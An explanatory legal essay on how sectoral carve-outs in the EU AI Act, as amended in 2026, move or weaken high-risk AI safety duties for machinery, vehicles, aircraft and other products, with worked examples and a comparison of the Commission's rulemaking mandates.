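# Sectoral carve-outs from general AI law and what they do to safety requirements

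## What is a sectoral carve-out?

A sectoral carve-out is a provision in a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) that removes, replaces or weakens the law's duties for one industry because that industry has its own rules. The leading general AI law is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024. They amended it in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Several of the 2026 amendments change what falls under the AI Act and what falls under industry-specific law.

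A general, or "horizontal", AI law sets duties for AI across all industries. The EU's AI Act grades its duties by risk. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, it bans a short list of practices such as social scoring, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about chatbots and deep fakes, and leaves most AI systems to existing law. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have a separate chapter. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as filtering job applications or scoring a person's credit. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

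Sector law means the safety or conduct rules of one industry, such as those for approving vehicle models, certifying aircraft or supervising banks. Much of it is older than the AI Act, and most of it deals with hazards unrelated to AI.

A lawmaker can have good reasons to want both general AI rules and sector rules. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the Official Journal, the legislators wrote that the high-risk rules deal with risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and opacity. These risks arise in both loan-scoring tools and surgical robots, so a legislature that writes one general duty doesn't have to repeat it for each industry or risk leaving one out. Sector regulators know how a press crushes a hand or how an aircraft loses lift, knowledge that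 a general law will never contain. Having both sets of rules duplicates work for companies, which may face two sets of documents and two assessors.

A carve-out is only one answer to that duplication, and a fairly drastic one. The AI Act already lets providers (the companies that develop a system and sell it under their name) include its tests and paperwork in the files that product law requires. The company then does the work once but still has both duties. A carve-out removes one of the duties or changes who enforces it.

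### Why a carve-out is not lex specialis

Sectoral carve-outs work differently from the old legal principle *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, although people often describe them as an application of it. Under that principle, the more specific of two conflicting rules prevails.

Under lex specialis, a sector rule overrides a general law only where the two conflict. Suppose a sector law ordered a manufacturer to delete a machine's logs after one month, while a general law ordered it to keep them for six. The manufacturer could not obey both, so the sector rule would win on that point alone. If the sector law instead required at least one month of logs, or had no rule on logs, the manufacturer could comply with both laws by keeping the logs for six months, and both would bind in full. The AI Act likewise starts from the position that it applies alongside sector laws. Article 8(2) makes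 the provider of a product containing AI responsible for meeting all the requirements that apply to the product, and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) tells software developers that they must observe sector laws, such as those on medical devices, in addition to the Act.

A carve-out written into the statute takes effect whether or not any two rules conflict, whereas lex specialis changes nothing when rules merely overlap. Legislators took machinery out of the direct reach of the high-risk rules in 2026 because, they said, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

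The difference between lex specialis and a statutory exclusion matters most where the sector law does not address an issue. Under lex specialis the general rule still applies, because nothing in the sector law conflicts with it, whereas a statutory exclusion leaves a gap until somebody writes a sector rule. A court also applies lex specialis after the fact, to the two provisions before it, while a legislature enacts a carve-out in advance and can exempt a whole class of products from entire chapters of the general law.

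### How European product-safety law works

The AI Act's regulatory system is based on EU law for ordinary products. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision that set a common framework for EU product rules. Because the Act and product laws share this framework, legislators can move AI duties between them with little redrafting. The system has five steps.

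1. Legislators put essential requirements into the law. These are goals, usually without technical detail: the product must be safe in this or that respect.
2. European standards organisations write harmonised standards that turn the goals into specifications. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a product that follows it enjoys a presumption of compliance. Companies may ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way.
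3. Before sale, the product goes through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law. For many products the manufacturer does this alone.
4. For riskier products, a notified body does the checking. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. A product that passes bears the CE mark.
5. After sale, national market surveillance authorities inspect products and can order a company to withdraw or recall them.

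The second step is running late for AI. The European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by an outside notified body if they follow harmonised standards. But under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a maker of a product with high-risk AI keeps that option only if standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover the AI requirements too. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to pay for the outside assessment.

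Software also fits poorly into a system designed for products that are finished when they leave the factory. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a hospital triage system that its provider retrains nightly for about a month, because an outbreak has changed the mix of patients, while the hospital's own engineers modify it separately. The AI Act requires monitoring after sale and a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so someone has to decide when the system is no longer the one that passed its assessment. Ferrario argues that the Act provides a way to handle changes over time but largely leaves it to sector law and other instruments to decide whether two versions in use at the same time count as the same system. If he is right, the general law relies on sector law even where there is no carve-out.

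### What the AI Act demands of a high-risk system

The high-risk requirements are Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Article 8 tells providers to meet the rest in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. In plain words, and following the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, the others come to this:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, tests the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
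- Data quality (Article 10): the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for harmful biases and correct them.
- Documentation (Article 11): before sale, the provider writes a technical file from which an authority can judge compliance.
- Logging (Article 12): the system records events automatically, so that investigators can trace what it did.
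- Transparency (Article 13): the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, gets instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy and its known limits.
- Human oversight (Article 14): people can understand the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them notice their own tendency to over-rely on it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system performs consistently, copes with errors and faults, and resists attacks such as tampering with its training data.

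Other articles add duties that matter just as much in practice, including quality management (Article 17), monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). A product law can include the seven items above and still omit these duties.

Few of the requirements in the list are numerical. They mostly depend on terms such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "as far as technically feasible", which gives a great deal of influence to whoever writes the standard and whoever carries out the assessment. A requirement can therefore change in effect when it is moved from one law to another, even if its wording stays the same.

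### Six devices

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly to products covered by Section A, but only through the sector's own law to products covered by Section B. Several of the methods below depend on this split, but legislators can also use others.

1. Exclusion takes an industry's products out of most of the general law. Example: Article 2(2) leaves only a handful of the AI Act's articles in force for high-risk AI in aircraft.
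2. Relocation into sector law moves the duties elsewhere. Example: machinery went from Section A to Section B in 2026, and the Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.
3. Deemed compliance treats obedience to one law as obedience to another. Example: under Article 42(3), a system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.
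4. Substitution of the supervisor keeps the duty and changes the enforcer. Example: under Article 75(1), the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, unless the system belongs to a product under Annex I.
5. Narrowing of a definition shrinks the class of things that the duty covers. Example: under Article 6(1a), AI that serves only convenience or performance optimisation is no safety component.
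6. Delay postpones the duty. Example: the high-risk rules for products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The devices differ a good deal in how much they remove. Exclusion and relocation have the same immediate effect, because the general duty stops applying under both. The difference is whether anyone has to write a replacement, and by when.

Deemed compliance is milder, at least on paper, because the company must still satisfy a rule in another law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products of every kind, so Article 42(3) is not strictly a sectoral carve-out, but the same technique works for a single industry. A new Article 2(13) will introduce something similar. It instructs the Commission to specify, by delegated act (a binding rule that Parliament or Council can block but not amend), where particular AI Act duties may give way to a Section A product law that already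 protects people equally well or better.

Narrowing a definition is the least visible way to create a carve-out, and the 2026 change includes a provision that limits the narrowing. According to the recital that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, whether a component has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines. Under that rule alone, a provider could avoid the high-risk label by understating the product's purpose. Article 6(1b) closes much of this gap by treating a system as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that schedules lift journeys to cut waiting times is a safety component if a fault could send the lift off with the doors open. Companies and authorities would then argue about the effects of a failure, which is a technical question.

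Each year of delay increases the number of designs that never have to comply. Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The legislators stated in the preamble that one lawfully sold unit is enough to extend the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer who sells the first unit in July 2028 may therefore keep selling that model, unchanged, for years without complying.

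### Measuring a carve-out

Comparing industries requires asking the same questions of each. Five are enough: which duty is legally binding, when it takes effect, who checks compliance before sale, who enforces the duty afterwards, and what the penalty is.

The baseline is the AI Act's treatment of AI in a product that remains in Section A. Articles 8 to 15 and the related provider duties apply from 2 August 2028. The check before sale follows the procedure in the product's own law, extended to cover the AI requirements, so a notified body takes part where that law requires one. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules after sale. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist from myctrl.tools, gives the maximum penalty as €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, and since 2026 for slightly larger ones too, the maximum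 is the lower of the two figures.

All five answers matter, because a duty can keep its wording and still fail on any of the other four. Two sector laws might contain the same sentence on human oversight, but they would not protect a worker equally if one had an outside engineer test the stop button and the other had the manufacturer sign a declaration that no authority ever reads.

Dilution means that a safety duty that would have applied no longer applies, applies later, or applies in a weaker or less enforceable form. A carve-out does not necessarily cause dilution. Sector law may protect people equally well, as legislators required for machinery when they told the Commission to ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act. It may protect them better, for instance where an authority must approve every model before sale and the general law would have let the company check itself. Or it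 may protect them less, for example if the industry has no rule on training data. Legislators say the 2026 changes do not reduce protection, but this is a statement of intent that has to be tested industry by industry.

Two things complicate the test. First, no company has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements, so a carve-out would remove only future duties, and the fair comparison is with the 2024 text and its dates. Second, a carve-out can raise protection in one respect and lower it in another. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to weigh risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as to health and safety, but the legislators told the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation. Replacement rules could match or exceed the AI Act's protection against crushed hands without covering a warehouse robot that recognises some workers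 less reliably than others, unless the Commission treats that as a safety problem too.

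## What still applies once a product leaves the general AI rules?

Article 6(1) of the AI Act determines whether the AI in a product is high-risk. If it is, and the product is covered by a law listed in Section B of Annex I, Article 2(2) removes almost all the obligations that come with that classification. A carmaker can therefore sell a braking system that the Act classes as high-risk without having to meet any of the Act's high-risk requirements. Since July 2026, the same has been true for forklift manufacturers.

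### When AI in a product is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an Annex I law covers, or is such a product itself, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply this test. A system can be high-risk however it is delivered, including as a software update or a remote service. Software can also be the product, because the Machinery Regulation covers some software directly.

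The second condition covers more products than its wording suggests. Some laws, including those on toys and machinery, let a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of hiring a notified body. The Commission still counts such products as requiring third-party assessment because, in its view, legislators judged them risky enough for extra scrutiny. Following the standards therefore doesn't remove the high-risk label. The new Article 6(1c) narrows the condition by excluding assessments that a law requires only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. If a connected thermostat needs an outside check solely because its radio might cause interference, its AI is not high-risk.

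These guidelines are a draft from May 2026 that predates the amended Act by two months. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, expected the final text by the end of the year.

### Stated purpose against the effects of failure

Most arguments about Article 6(1) will be about what counts as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the two alternatives in the 2024 definition, under which a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous, and defines the first. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it serves only "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance,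 performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

The purpose test relies on what the provider has written in the instructions, sales material and technical file. The failure test in Article 6(1b) depends on how the system is built and what happens when it goes wrong, so the provider has much less control over the result. The European Commission illustrates the difference with a household gas appliance. AI that optimises combustion has an efficiency purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because a fault would leave people cold or with a larger bill.

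According to the general part of the European Commission's draft, a provider also can't rely on a clause in its terms of service that rules out high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote them. But the provider makes the first assessment, and an authority may review it later or not at all.

The failure test works well when AI controls something dangerous and less well when AI only adds protection. Suppose a camera warns a forklift driver about people behind the truck, and the manufacturer sells it as driver assistance. If the camera fails, the truck is as dangerous as one that never had a camera, so the manufacturer could argue that the failure endangers nobody. The Commission's draft gives this argument some support by equating endangerment with an increase in hazard, but it also counts a fault that "prevents a protective response", which helps the authority. The authority could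 also argue that drivers who trust a warning system probably look over their shoulders less, so they are more dangerous when it fails to warn them. The purpose test should settle this case anyway, because a warning about people is hard to describe as anything but a way to prevent injuries.

The drafting leaves a smaller gap for damage to property. The definition in Article 3(14) covers failures that endanger persons or property, but Article 6(1b), which overrides the exclusion for convenience and efficiency functions, refers only to "health and safety". If software tunes a heating system for economy and its worst fault is a flooded cellar, the provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and that Article 6(1b) does not override the exclusion. An authority would answer that a function which can flood a cellar is not "non-safety related", so the exclusion does not apply.

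The new wording may therefore change little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the 2026 amendments as a whole "more cosmetic than real". That seems about right for the definition of a safety component, since the old text, sensibly read, would not have covered a music recommender in a toy either. Ståhl and Romani (2026), two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, worry in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that any further narrowing could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. Under the adopted text, braking stays in that category under both tests, because it exists to prevent injuries and a brake that fails to engage or engages for no reason can cause them.

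### The two lists

After classification, everything depends on which part of Annex I contains the product's law.

- Section A has eleven laws. They cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, and in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood.
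- Section B has nine. They cover aviation security, two- and three-wheel vehicles, farm and forestry vehicles, marine equipment, railways, the approval of motor vehicles, the general safety of motor vehicles, civil aviation (for aircraft, drones and their parts) and, since July 2026, machinery.

The Commission's draft describes Section A as the laws built on the common framework for CE-marked products, and Section B as other product legislation. Machinery fits the description of Section A better, because its law relies on the same CE-marking procedures as the laws on lifts and toys. A public authority examines the design of cars and aircraft before anyone may sell them, which is a reasonable ground for leaving them to sector law. That ground is weaker for machinery, because manufacturers assess many machines themselves.

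### What Article 2(2) leaves in force

For high-risk AI in a Section B product, Article 2(2) now leaves these provisions:

- Article 6(1), the classification itself;
- Article 60a, on tests in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend the sector laws so that the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under them;
- Article 110, which lets consumer organisations rely on the AI Act in collective actions;
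- Article 111, on systems already on the market;
- Article 112, on the Commission's reviews of the Act.

Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials before sale), also apply, but only where the sector law has already incorporated the high-risk requirements.

None of these provisions obliges a manufacturer to test a system, keep its logs or report an accident. Only Articles 102 to 109 have real consequences, and they are addressed to the Commission. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) pointed out that they refer only to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15). The rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting are elsewhere in the Act, so these articles do not cover them. For machinery, the legislators gave the Commission a longer list that includes all three.

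In the meantime, only the existing sector law protects people, and it usually contains very little about AI. TÜV AI.Lab (2026) examined twelve EU product laws during the debate over the amendment. It found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of them and only partial ones in the law on machinery. TÜV companies earn money from conformity assessments, so they gain from keeping products inside the AI Act, but anyone can check the finding against the published laws. The general safety rules in those laws still apply to products that use AI. A lift must not crush people, for example, whether or not software closes the doors. But the laws mostly lack rules for failures specific to AI, such as those caused by training data that left out people in dark clothing.

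### Tests on real roads and in real warehouses

The new Article 60a is the one place where the AI Act may allow exceptions to sector law instead of deferring to it. Companies that develop AI for cars, trains or machines need to test it outside the laboratory before it is ready for approval, but sector law may not allow an unapproved product to operate there. Article 60a lets each member state permit such tests for Section B products. A state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before the framework takes effect. The framework must require the company to agree on a test plan with the sector's authority, and it must apply most of the safeguards that Article 60 sets for tests of other high-risk AI, including rules on informed consent and on how long a test may last.

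The tests must comply with the sector's own law, but under Article 60a(6) requirements in that law do not prevent them "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". The scope of this exception is unclear. On a broad reading, a state could allow an unapproved braking system onto public roads even though vehicle law has its own conditions for trials. The stated purpose of the tests is also odd, because they verify conformity with Articles 8 to 15, which don't bind the products concerned. The legislators explain in the preamble that sector laws will contain corresponding requirements in due course.

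### What a Section A product keeps

A lift or a medical device remains under the full high-risk regime, but its manufacturer goes through only one assessment procedure, because Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the assessment in the product's own law. Since 2026 that assessment also explicitly covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Where a notified body carries out the assessment, parts of Annex VII of the AI Act entitle it to see the data the provider used for training and testing and, as a last resort, the trained model. Sector laws written before the AI Act generally don't give assessors this right explicitly.

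The legislators clarified that a manufacturer does not have to hire a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI, so it can still use the standards route. If a system falls under a Section A law and also has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, the procedure in the product law takes precedence.

Article 43(3) has a transitional rule to avoid a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law may also check AI requirements if authorities have verified certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for products take effect.

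Three further provisions let companies merge paperwork: Article 8(2) for tests and documents, Article 9(10) for risk management and Article 17(3) for quality management. A lift company with a risk register can add the AI's failure modes to it instead of opening a second register. The Commission must publish guidelines on all three by 1 August 2027.

Ståhl and Romani argue that provisions like these already let the Act prevent duplication, so machinery didn't need to be taken out. The amendment's preamble partly supports them, since it describes the AI requirements as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. A few paragraphs later, it justifies moving machinery by possible overlaps. Both statements are defensible, because a small company may still have to pay for two sets of advice on rules that don't repeat each other, and nobody will know how much the merger provisions save until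 the Commission's guidelines exist. But this also means that legislators moved machinery before anyone had tried the milder solution of merging the duties. For Section A products, they left an intermediate option, the power in Article 2(13) to switch off individual duties where product law protects people equally well.

### Later dates and old models

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the 2024 text provided, to systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software. They apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028. The instructions to sector lawmakers in Articles 102 to 109 have applied since 27 July 2026.

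Models already on sale on those dates stay exempt. Under Article 111(2), only "significant changes" end the exemption, but recital 39 in the preamble says it lasts "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". A court would give the article priority, since a recital cannot override it. Neither text settles whether retraining on fresh data changes a design, and this will be the usual kind of change for AI that learns from experience. A provider that retrains its person-detection model every quarter could argue that the architecture is the same, and an authority could reply that the requirements concern the model's behaviour, which has changed.

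The exemption covers only duties under the AI Act. When the Commission adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, older forklift models will get a similar exemption only if the Commission writes one into its rules.

### One braking system in three products

Ståhl and Romani open their article with the example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect people and brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system misses him, and the driver brakes by hand. Afterwards nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault, because there is no record.

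Suppose a company sells the same camera model to three manufacturers. One uses it to brake a forklift, one to brake a car, and one to stop a lift's doors and hold the lift still while somebody is in the doorway. Suppose also that each product's own law requires an outside assessment of the system. The AI is then high-risk in all three products, and it can fail in the same way in each, by not detecting a person. The duties from 2 August 2028 are as follows.

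| | Lift (Section A) | Forklift (Section B since 2026) | Car (Section B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15: risk management, data, logs, oversight, accuracy | Bind the manufacturer directly | Do not bind directly; the Commission must put matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by the same date | Do not bind directly; the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules |
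| Quality management, monitoring after sale, incident reports (Articles 17, 72, 73) | Bind directly | The Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect them | Only what vehicle law requires |
| Check before sale | Notified body, which also examines the AI requirements | Procedure in the Machinery Regulation | Approval authority, under vehicle law |
| Duties of the organisation that uses the product (Article 26) | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |
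| Tests in real conditions before sale | Article 60 | Article 60a, if the member state allows it | Article 60a, if the member state allows it |
| Model already on sale before the date | Exempt until its design changes significantly | Depends on the Commission's new rules | Depends on vehicle law |
| Fines under the AI Act for breach of the high-risk rules | Yes | No | No |

Training data with too few people who crouch or carry loads would breach Article 10 in the lift. In the car, the same defect would breach the law only if vehicle rules cover it, for instance through a test with a crouching dummy. In the forklift, whether it is a breach depends on what the Commission writes. The car's rules may still protect people at least as well as Article 10. A government test track may reveal a blind spot that a manufacturer's own data audit would miss, and the lift's manufacturer might satisfy Article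 10 with good paperwork and still have a poor detector.

The least noticed difference is in the fourth row. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 2(2) removes these duties for forklifts, and the Commission does not have to reflect Article 26 in the Machinery Regulation. The owner of an office block will therefore have to keep the logs of its lift's AI, but a warehouse owner will have no such duty under the AI Act for its forklifts. Workplace-safety law still applies to the warehouse, but the driver in Ståhl and Romani's story lacked the kind of record that Article 26 would have preserved.

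### Do the bans still apply in a car?

Read literally, Article 2(2) has the strange result of exempting the more dangerous AI in a product from rules that bind the less dangerous AI. For high-risk AI in a Section B product, such as a safety component in a car, "only" the listed provisions apply. The list contains neither Article 5, which prohibits practices such as manipulation and emotion recognition at work, nor Article 50, which requires openness about AI. A voice assistant in the same car is not a safety component, so Article 2(2) does not cover it. The carmaker must therefore make sure that drivers know they are talking to a machine, and must not use the assistant to manipulate them.

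The Commission's draft guidelines do not settle this question. They repeat the 2024 version of Article 2(2), including the word "only", and do not discuss prohibitions or transparency in that passage. Advice from law firms is compatible with either reading. Squire Patton Boggs told car businesses that they must already comply with the prohibitions, "where relevant", without distinguishing between the systems in a car. Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that AI that vehicle law does not regulate stays under the AI Act, which leaves open what happens to AI that vehicle law does regulate.

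The 2026 amendment gives the literal reading some support. The legislators lengthened the list in Article 2(2) and added two new bans to Article 5 in the same regulation, but they did not add Article 5 to the list. The 2024 text of Article 60 already made tests of other high-risk AI subject to the bans, and the legislators kept that condition when they widened the article. Article 60a incorporates most of Article 60, but not the paragraph containing that condition.

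But nobody can apply the word "only" in Article 2(2) with complete consistency. Article 6(1) depends on the term "safety component", which is defined in Article 3, and Article 3 is not on the list. So Article 2(2) must leave some unlisted provisions in place. A court could conclude that it displaces only the duties that follow from the high-risk label. Article 111(2), which is on the list, expressly preserves the application of Article 5.

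The dates make the literal reading even harder to defend. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, but Article 6(1) applies to products only from August 2028. If no AI in a car is "classified as high-risk" before then, the bans cover a car's braking system today but would stop covering it when the high-risk rules take effect for lifts and medical devices. It's hard to believe that anyone intended this. A defender of the literal reading could reply that Article 60a uses the classification for tests that may take place now, so it must already exist. Even so, European courts read provisions in the light of their purpose, and the purpose of Article 2(2) was to avoid a second safety regime for vehicles and aircraft, not to permit manipulation in them.

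The dispute matters little for cars, because emergency braking doesn't involve social scoring, but it matters more for machinery used in workplaces. A robot arm might use a camera to infer from the operator's face that he is agitated, and slow down. Article 5 has an exception for emotion recognition on safety grounds, so this function would probably be lawful even if the ban applied. If the employer also used the readings to decide who is fit for promotion, the exception would not cover that use, and the literal reading would give the employer an argument that the ban does not apply to the system. Evaluating workers is also a use listed in Annex III. The legislators specified which assessment procedure prevails in such a case for Section A products, but not for Section B products.

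## Who writes the replacement rules, and must they?

Once legislators take a product out of the AI Act's high-risk regime, the European Commission writes any AI requirements that go into the product's own law. Whether it has to write them, and by when, depends on the product. It has a fixed deadline for machinery but none for cars, aircraft or trains.

### How the Commission makes rules

The Commission can make binding rules only where a law gives it the power. An implementing act sets uniform rules for how member states apply a law but cannot change the law itself. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act can "supplement or amend" the non-essential elements of a law, provided that legislators define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power.

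Parliament and the Council control delegated acts. According to the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*, the Commission drafts the act and must consult experts designated by each member state before adopting it. Either institution can then stop the act by objecting within a set period, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. The period is three months for acts under the AI Act and two months for machinery, and either institution can double it. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. They rarely do either. In roughly the first decade after delegated acts were introduced in 2009, they objected 15 times and never revoked a power. Most of the influence therefore comes earlier, in the meetings with national experts, which Parliament's own experts may attend.

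For implementing acts, by contrast, a committee of national experts examines the Commission's draft. Under the stricter of two procedures, the committee can stop the act if 55 per cent of the countries, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote against it. The Commission may then revise the draft or go to an appeal committee. Neither Parliament nor the Council can block the result. This matters for carve-outs because some sector laws rely heavily on implementing acts. Five of the seven paragraphs on AI that legislators added to aviation law in 2026 concern implementing acts, so Parliament could protest against weak AI rules made under those five but could not veto them.

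Limiting delegation to "non-essential elements" keeps political choices with elected legislators, and the Court of Justice decides for itself what counts as essential. In 2012 it annulled a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders, because letting border guards stop and search ships affected fundamental rights and required a political choice. Legislators could therefore take machinery out of the high-risk regime, but they could not leave the Commission to decide how much protection factory workers deserve, so they set that level themselves and delegated the detail.

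Article 2(13) of the AI Act comes closer to the limit, because it lets the Commission switch off duties that legislators enacted. The preamble describes the power as covering non-essential elements, but this would not bind a court. The Commission's best defence would be that legislators set the condition (another law must give equal protection) and left it only a technical comparison. Some of the comparisons won't be very technical, though. Deciding whether a rule on clinical trials protects patients as well as a rule on biased training data means weighing one kind of harm against another.

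### Three instructions to the Commission

The European Union now has three different formulas in force for relating the AI Act to sector law.

| | Cars, aircraft, trains and the other older Section B products | Machinery | Section A products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | AI Act requirements "shall be taken into account" | Requirements must be "reflected" | Duties "may be limited" |
| AI Act duties covered | Articles 8 to 15 | The relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 |
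| Deadline | None | New rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | Commission must adopt acts by 2 August 2027 |
| Test | The Commission considered the requirements | Protection "consistent with" the AI Act | Equal or higher protection in product law, and no overall reduction |
| If the Commission does nothing | Existing sector law continues alone | Machinery law continues with its few existing rules on AI | The AI Act applies in full from 2 August 2028 |

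"Taken into account" is the weakest formula, mainly because the duty arises only when the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components under the sector law. If it adopts none, it breaks no obligation. When it does, it must consider Articles 8 to 15, but it may depart from them for good reasons. A court might annul an act whose drafters had ignored the AI Act entirely, but would be much less likely to do so if they had discussed automatic logging and explained why the sector didn't need it.

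There is a decent case for leaving the content of the replacement rules open. The preamble refers to the "technical and regulatory specificities" of aviation, and a regulator with decades of experience of autopilots may have better rules on human oversight than a general law could supply. But that doesn't explain the missing deadline, because legislators could have set one and still let the Commission decide the content. The preamble's assurance that matching requirements will follow "in due course" doesn't oblige the Commission to finish by any date.

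"Reflected" is stronger because legislators also required the Commission to ensure a consistent level of protection. A court can roughly compare two levels of protection. The Commission need not copy the AI Act, and the word "relevant" gives it some choice over which requirements to carry across. The machinery list also includes the provider's duty to keep logs (Article 19).

Article 2(13) works in the opposite direction, since Section A products start with the full set of duties and the Commission may only reduce them. It may not limit monitoring after sale, incident reporting or the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. Where it may limit a duty, the product law must protect "health, safety or fundamental rights" at least as well as that duty does. Because of the word "or", a manufacturer could argue that a product law which matches Article 10 on safety passes the test even if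 it has nothing on discrimination. The separate condition that overall protection must not fall should defeat that argument, at least where the AI can discriminate.

Few duties specific to AI are likely to qualify soon. TÜV AI.Lab's survey of twelve product laws found AI requirements only in the law on machinery, which has since left Section A. A law with no rule on training data can hardly protect people from bad training data as well as Article 10 does. The better candidates are general duties that product law already has in some form, such as technical files, quality management and checks by importers and distributors. Relying on product law for these would save companies some paperwork with little loss to the public.

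The Commission's inaction hurts different people under each formula. If it does nothing about Section A, manufacturers keep duties they hoped to shed and will probably complain. If it does nothing about machinery, the people who work beside the machines are less protected, and many won't know that a rule was due. Parliament's veto also has different effects. Parliament can reject a lax act under Article 2(13) with little harm, because the AI Act's own duties then stay in place, but rejecting a lax machinery act would leave workers with even less protection until the Commission produced a better one.

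### What happened when the Commission missed a deadline

Chemicals law offers the clearest test of a deadline for the Commission. A 2012 regulation on biocidal products, such as disinfectants and insecticides, bars in principle active substances that disrupt the hormone system. It gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt delegated acts with scientific criteria for identifying such substances. After critics attacked its published draft criteria in the summer of 2013 as unscientific and bad for the internal market, the Commission decided to carry out an impact assessment before adopting any.

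Sweden formally called on the Commission to act and then sued in July 2014. France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland, the Council and Parliament intervened on Sweden's side. In December 2015 the General Court of the European Union, in its *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), found that the Commission had breached a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation". The court held that neither criticism of the draft nor the impact assessment excused the delay. The regulation did not require the assessment, which could not have changed the deadline in any case. Legislators had already balanced trade against health, and the Commission could not reopen that balance by delaying.

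The Commission had also argued that the date was only a target. The court rejected this, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), in which the Council's lawyers considered that the same reasoning applies to implementing acts.

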